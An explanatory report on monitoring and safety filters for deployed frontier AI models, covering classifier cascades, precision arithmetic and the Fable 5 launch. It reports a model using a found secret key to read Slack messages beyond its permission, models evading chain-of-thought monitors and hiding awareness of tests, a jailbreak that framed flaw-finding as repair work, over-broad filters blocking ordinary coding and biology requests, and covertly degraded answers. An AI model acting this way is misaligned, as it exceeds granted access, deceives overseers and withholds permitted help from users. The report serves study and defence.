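# Monitoring and Guardrails for Advanced AI Systems After Release

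## What can be watched after an AI system is released

An advanced AI system consists of a large trained model and the software around it, including user accounts, filters, the tools the model can use, and the records the company keeps. These systems answer questions and write computer code. Many now work as agents, meaning the model uses tools over many steps, for example to run programs or use websites. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release. Deployment is the period of real use, by customers or by the developer's own staff.

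Monitoring is the repeated measurement or review of a deployed system's inputs, outputs, actions and users. A guardrail is a technical measure that blocks, limits or redirects what the system does while it runs. Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on its warnings, and a guardrail needs monitoring to trigger it. Together they are only part of the defence. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, evaluating it before release, monitoring its use and controlling who has access.

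### Why testing before release is not enough

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a test shows only what it did on the runs the testers made. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 runs. Testers who make 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it, but it would occur about 1,000 times a day in a service with 10 million daily sessions.

Real use also differs from tests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that testers mostly work in controlled settings, while many different people use a released model, with many combinations of tools and surrounding software. Developers can narrow this gap by replaying real work. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, OpenAI took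 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn, while another AI model imitated the tools' replies. A judge model was then shown each replay alongside the original and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the replay 42.6% of the time; a judge that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. OpenAI still treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers bring different work.

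Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older models tested.

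Those models were answering a direct question, and a model may not mention being tested unless asked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after each interaction whether it had been in a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the model identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for its predecessor, while unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

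It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes robot control, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous runs, but the researchers found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one run, the model wrote that it was in a simulation and that refusal might be the correct answer, but then followed the operator's instruction. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model behaved as its developers intended, because the model so often said that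 it was being tested.

Only real traffic lets testers compare a model's behavior in evaluations with its behavior in actual use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions a test in each setting; a much higher rate in safety evaluations suggests that the scenarios look contrived. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of Astra's replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. With those cases excluded, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Opus figures show that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it is unaware of one.

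### The path of one request

In one of OpenAI's replayed tasks, for example, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. The model looked inside a running service's settings, found a secret access key and used it to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed it to take the key.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which describes practice at the large AI companies, groups the automated checks on such a request under "detection and intervention". Software scans the model's inputs and outputs, and more serious concerns trigger stronger responses. The details differ between providers, but the stages are broadly as follows.

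At the account level, the provider can see who signed up (as far as it has checked), where log-ins come from and what the user has done before. An engineer fixing a bug would raise no alarm at this level. The provider can close the account, demand proof of identity or limit what the user can reach. Some providers also use vetted access, which restricts a model, or a version with fewer blocks, to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

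The prompt then goes through an input filter, often a safety classifier, which is a smaller automated model that checks whether an exchange belongs to a forbidden category. The classifier can check both the new prompt and the conversation so far. If it flags them, the provider can block the request or send it to a less capable fallback model, which answers in place of the stronger one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an attacker can get past classifiers built by prompting a language model if they split a harmful task into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. The request about notifications is harmless, so any sensible filter would let it through.

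While the model works, the provider can also inspect its activations and, for many models, the reasoning text they write before they act. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. Small classifiers can check them with little computation for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. In higher-risk uses of Astra, detecting such a pattern pauses the output until a separate check blocks the answer or lets it continue. Automated review of the reasoning text, known as chain-of-thought monitoring, might catch the plan to use the secret key before any command runs, but only if the plan appears in the text. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try.

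Tool calls show what the model does, including the commands it runs, the files it opens and the keys it uses. A mistaken tool call can also cause damage outside the conversation. A provider or customer can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks, or require a person's approval before certain steps. A permission rule that kept Astra out of the service's settings would have protected the Slack messages regardless of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions is weaker in this respect, because it runs alongside the agent and does not hold each step for approval. The company accepts that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

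An output filter is the last automated check before the user reads the answer. It can withhold text, and fixed-rule tools can search generated code for known security flaws. In the Slack case, the filter might receive only a correct diagnosis of the duplicate notifications.

After the live checks, providers can use stored logs and human review. Investigators can search the logs for what those checks missed, including patterns that appear only when they link several sessions. Reviewers can judge ambiguous cases, close accounts and report severe cases to the police. But human review is slow and may require reading private conversations. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider discards prompts and answers after processing each request. OpenAI keeps to those commitments while monitoring Astra, so it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation.

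How much of this path exists depends on how the request arrives. OpenAI does not run its monitor for unauthorised actions on Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot join the steps into one record or pause the work. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may see nothing. One participant in NIST's workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

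### Misuse, cyberattacks and faulty behaviour

The Slack case involved no malicious user, so the evidence and the remedy differ from those in a misuse case. In misuse, a person tries to get something harmful from the model, perhaps with a jailbreak, an input designed to get past the model's safeguards. The provider can look for evidence in the account, the prompts and the pattern of requests, and can refuse the requests or ban the user. Misalignment is behaviour by a model that departs from what its developers and users intend. The evidence of misalignment is a gap between the instruction and the action. Banning the user would achieve nothing, so the provider has to stop the agent, limit its permissions or correct the model.

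Cyberattacks can fall on either side of this division. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate routes to severe cyber harm. An outsider can also cause harm through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads and obeys. The user's account and original prompt may then both be legitimate. The victim sees much the same damage in each case, but the provider needs to know which route the attack took.

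Besides this dramatic kind of misalignment, faulty behaviour includes invented facts, flattery and plain errors, which a monitor for weapons or hacking requests is not designed to catch.

OpenAI runs separate monitors for misuse and misalignment. In the misuse system, a fast classifier picks out biological, chemical and cyber topics, then a slower reasoning model classifies whether an answer is prohibited. The misalignment monitor compares the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and let the work resume. This makes sense for misalignment because the user often knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but it would be a poor way to handle a suspected attacker.

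### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, shows how unsettled the wider field is. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal agency staff and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

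| Category | Question | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers to check against |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
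| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Models that act differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Rules that change and vary by country |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

The security category includes both misuse by people and deception by models, so a company could report that it does "security monitoring" while watching for only one of them.

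Participants raised some problems that applied to every category. They had no trusted standards for methods and tools; one described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and another did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. A developer may not learn how people use its model inside another firm's product unless that firm passes the information on, and activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Participants were also unsure where to report incidents. Qualified staff are hard to find, and human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of a growing service.

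This account of what practitioners find difficult draws on notes and selected papers, so it cannot show how common each difficulty is. The literature search ended in June 2025, more than a year before OpenAI extended its misalignment monitoring to Astra's customers. The staffing problem, however, follows from arithmetic and does not depend on anyone's opinion.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Most people who use an AI system do nothing harmful with it. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all sessions that really are harmful. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that really are harmful, is then:

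precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million sessions a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful sessions but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct (a precision of about 0.9%). At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours to check one day's flags.

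A second check could look only at flagged sessions, keeping 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That would leave 81 true flags and about 100 false ones, a precision near 45%, and two people could review them in a day. This is a reason to run a first filter that uses little compute on every session, and a second that uses more compute on the sessions the first one flags. The second check's task is harder, because the only harmless sessions it receives are those the first check wrongly flagged. It also can't recover harmful sessions that the first check missed. In this example, the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 harmful sessions, up from 10 with the first check alone.

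Monitoring only higher-risk accounts also raises precision. If the provider applied the original monitor only to accounts where 1 session in 1,000 was harmful, precision would be about 47% without a second check, but harmful sessions on all other accounts would go unexamined.

False flags can also disrupt users' work. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging activity would interrupt fewer people but miss more harm.

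The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to establish, because nobody has a list of the cases that a monitor missed. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, and reserves level 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, every level 4 flag so far has been a false alarm. The flags alone cannot show whether there were no real cases or the monitor missed them, and the synthetic tests measure detection only on the kinds of plan that the testers thought to invent.

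## The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safety classifiers checking every exchange. It had announced its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, but gave access only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has the same trained parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to vetted partners the same day, and the difference between the two products is the filtering.

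In its launch post, Anthropic named three subjects that the new filters cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Flagged requests go to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. A fourth filter covered work on building frontier AI models and was at first invisible to users.

### How the classifiers learn

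Anthropic's researchers published the basic method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what the filter should block and allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the rules block help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of school chemistry. Without the rules on what to allow, the classifier would refuse many more harmless questions.

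A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes example questions and answers for each category. Software produces more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by adding known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers mix in ordinary harmless queries and train a small language model on all of it to distinguish harmful text from harmless text. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and create new examples without waiting for real users to attempt something dangerous.

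The 2025 system used two such classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word) that the main model generated, the answer classifier estimated the chance that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues tested the filters by inviting 405 people to attack them, and about 183 took an active part. The testers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly every question in a subject. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). No jailbreak in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report at first looked like a full success because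 a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter fired.

On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model that relied only on its training to refuse them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

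The study's best-known figures come from a second system, which had rules about chemical weapons only, smaller classifiers and a much longer list of allowed subjects. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. Harmless chemistry questions were refused more often than average. The human testers had attacked only the strict prototype, so the study did not show that a filter with few false alarms could also withstand determined human attackers.

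### Cheap checks first

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the older design was weak because each of its two classifiers checked only half of the exchange, and an answer can look harmless without the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 2 of these in 226,000 queries against the new classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old design. The new classifier cost 50% more to run.

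The researchers reduced the computation required by using a cascade, in which a lightweight check passes only suspicious exchanges to a more intensive one. Users never notice false alarms at the first stage, so the first check can raise them fairly often.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. It takes the activations that the main model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

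score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations at one point in the text, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. One odd word can briefly raise the score, so the system uses a running average and reacts only when the score stays high. The probe adds very little computation. In the researchers' worked example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

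Exchanges that the probe flags go to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination beats either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, recording flags without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

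| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

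The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, they would have found about four, a difference that could be due to chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the paid programme found some for the two-stage cascade, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

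Anthropic's first stage is meant to pick out jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's cascade starts by sorting conversations by topic. In principle, Anthropic's approach lets more harmless questions about a sensitive subject through without a second check. The two designs have become more similar now that OpenAI also checks activations.

### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5's cyber filter uses the same two-stage design, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these would let an attacker work at scale.

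When a filter flags a request, the response depends on how the request arrived. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the user sees a notice naming that model. Anthropic's main programming interface instead returns a refusal with a category code by default, and the developer has to write a retry or switch on the automatic fallback to get an answer. A false alarm that is a small annoyance in the app can therefore halt an unattended program.

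In one internal test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short cyber task, and could go back and retry whenever a filter stopped it. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. On a benchmark of attacks on browser software, where nobody tried to evade the filter, Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. This suggests that the filter often responds more to a pattern that builds up over a task than to the opening request.

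Outside testers made about 100,000 attempts in a public contest and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. However, the contest used Opus 4.8 with filters similar to Fable's, and contestants could neither automate their attacks nor rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable's own filters and got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious agentic task, but not reliably a whole one.

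Anthropic expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack" by top experts, so they mainly delay attackers. The company says it wants jailbreaks to take enough time and resources that its staff can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. That plan depends as much on monitoring as on the filters.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the boundary of its cyber filter below the point where a request is likely to be harmful. The filter therefore blocks some requests that staff know are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin.

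The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes, because a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will still be blocked. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. An attacker who shifts the boundary a little gains access only to requests within the margin, which are unlikely to cause harm.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch because the model's cyber skills were dangerous and a more exact filter would have taken longer to build. The company wanted to offer the model's other abilities soon. In a later post, Anthropic divided cyber requests into four categories. "Dual use" refers to activities that both attackers and defenders carry out.

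| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it; developing exploits | Block until better controls on access exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; analysing logs | Allow, though the margin causes some false alarms |

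At launch, Anthropic put the cost of all this at less than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reported the same figure, along with an admission from Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, that the filters might block some harmless requests at first. In a service with 10 million sessions a day, 5% would be 500,000 sessions, nearly all of them harmless. The average also hides how unevenly the burden fell, because a novelist might never meet the filter and a security engineer might meet it every hour. (Nobody should set this 5% directly against the 0.05% from the earlier trial. A single session can contain hundreds of exchanges, and one flag is enough to count it.)

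Security researchers soon complained. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quoted Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, who found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the downgrade to Opus. Another researcher had the same trouble with a simple code review. *False Positives*, a trade-press report, describes how a request to scan source code for unused lines was sent to Opus. The filter seemed to affect C, C++ and Rust programmers most, and words in a file such as "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could trigger it.

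Anthropic lists secure coding and debugging as benign uses, so many of the blocks the researchers objected to were errors by the company's own standard.

Suiche thought the filter "seems to be keyword based". The system card describes a design that is not a list of words, and 10a Labs, which tested the filters for Anthropic, found that they picked up the wider pattern of an attack as well as risky terms. Both observations could be accurate, because the boundary is set so far towards the harmless end that a few security terms may be enough for an ordinary request to trigger the filter.

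Some outsiders accepted this tradeoff. Someone at an AI security start-up told TechCrunch that it was better to catch too many people at release and relax the guardrails over time. At first, though, false alarms increased. When the model returned on 1 July, after a US government order had taken it offline, Anthropic added a stricter cyber classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests than the original.

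Standard tests for excessive refusal would probably not have revealed the problem. In the system card's tests, Fable 5 declined only 0.01% of harmless prompts through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai. Such tests count prompts that don't get a proper answer, and for their purposes a reply from Opus 4.8 is a proper answer.

### Biology at launch and after

The margin was widest in biology, where the classifier in effect filtered the whole topic. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had found it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most queries tied to biology work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI safety documents, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions sent the user to Opus 4.8.

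Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons in its earlier models. The company was no longer confident that this was enough, because Mythos 5 could do real scientific work. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. It did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. In another, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model can substitute for some scarce expertise, which would help a weapons programme as well as a hospital.

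Filtering is difficult because legitimate research can look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can exploit this resemblance by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

By then Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution, with advice from internal and external experts, to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still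 went to a fallback model, now Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

If the new filter misses no more harmful requests than the old one, about 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were unnecessary. That condition is hard to check because Anthropic gives a figure for the fallbacks it removed, but says only that the new filter still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

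The broad block lasted 59 days, including almost three weeks when nobody could use the model at all. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold Fable back from everyone for weeks or months. This is a fair defence of the launch, because biologists lost nothing they had before and other users gained a better model. The defence weakens the longer a temporary block stays in place.

### The limits that users could not see

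The fourth filter worked differently. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, preserved the system card's original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). When Fable detected work on frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, it would answer the request itself instead of handing it to Opus, but less well and without telling the user. Anthropic could weaken the answer by changing the prompt, altering the model's activations or making small adjustments to its parameters. The company estimated the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

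The stated purpose was to avoid speeding up other developers, who might build equally powerful systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the complaints began. In a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which allowed a quicker launch with very few false positives.

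This argument has some merit, because each visible block shows an attacker that an attempt has failed, which helps them work out what the filter catches. But notices give the same information to attackers who want help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Anthropic had accepted visible notices for both. It is hard to see why secrecy should be more justified for someone designing a chip.

The reaction was fierce, even from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected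 that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and the company would pull further ahead of everyone else.

Lambert and Ball criticised the concealment, while Howard's objection would also apply to a visible limit. Anthropic conceded only the point about concealment. On 10 June, a day after the launch, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the API would receive a reason. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should have dropped this category of refusal.

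*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company gave two reasons for the limit besides the system card's concern about the pace of AI development. It cited its terms of service, which forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, and national security, because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. A blocked researcher in a friendly country who had no plan to compete could reasonably wonder which reason applied.

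### What a user is owed

A user who sees a refusal loses some time but can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, whereas one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may go on trusting it. For example, an engineer who asks for help with a new way of training models and gets poor code may conclude that the method doesn't work, and abandon a good idea or publish a false result without suspecting the tool. In a service that handles 10 million requests a day, 0.03% would mean 3,000 such answers.

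Secrecy also removes a check on the provider. Security researchers could report errors by Fable's cyber filter because they saw its notices. With the hidden limits, nobody outside the company could have tested the claim of "very few false positives", and Anthropic would have received few complaints to learn from. It therefore seems that users should at least be told when a filter has acted and which model answered.

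Deciding how much to explain is harder. A detailed account of what triggered the filter would help honest users fix their requests, but it would also help attackers disguise theirs. The category code in Anthropic's programming interface is a sensible compromise because it identifies the subject of concern without revealing exactly which requests are blocked. The code is of limited use to people who regularly work on that subject, since they also need a way to get their work done. Anthropic runs verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, through which these professionals can apply for looser filters.

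Most of this arrangement was still in place with Fable 5.2, the current version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, says that most applications send flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, the same fallback as in June. Developers who use the API still have to set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic also sells the newer Opus 5.5, but it would be a poor fallback for cyber requests. With its safeguards off, it scored 67.6% on a cyber benchmark where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, so it could provide much of the ability that the filter is meant to withhold. A fallback model has to stay weak in the dangerous subject while the main model improves. Programmers with harmless requests therefore lose more to false alarms with each new release of Fable, unless the filters become more precise at the same pace.

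## The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service three days after Fable 5's public release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another told Reuters that Anthropic had tested the model with the government and had its approval (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

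The warning came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who were testing Fable's safeguards that week. They found a jailbreak, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

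The administration and people close to Anthropic give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. People close to Anthropic describe a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no earlier sign that the government saw a threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

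The ban covered Anthropic's foreign staff because US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 for every customer. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the withdrawal of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports a complaint by the British MP Tom Tugendhat that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. Some businesses may not have known that they depended on Fable. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends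 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to look for internal tools that called the model automatically, and to check their contracts and policies before switching to another model.

### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and co-author of the international standards for reporting software flaws. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems. It complied when the researchers framed the job as ordinary repair work, and they turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps. Anthropic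 says the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw in one case.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the results in the report would have given an attacker very little. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because finding known and planted flaws doesn't show whether the technique would also lead Fable to flaws that no other model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

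### What changed before the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the controls on Fable in place, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who should not have them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again on 1 July.

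The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained in consultation with the government to catch the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. It also says the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it published no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot tell how large it is.

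Moussouris had predicted this kind of problem. She argued that any attempt to block the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. The day after Fable's return, she published a post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a minor example, in which its author's request for recent literature on jailbreaks triggered the filter and sent the conversation to Opus 4.8.

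NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This praise for the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department order that took them and the model off the market, because CAISI is part of that department.

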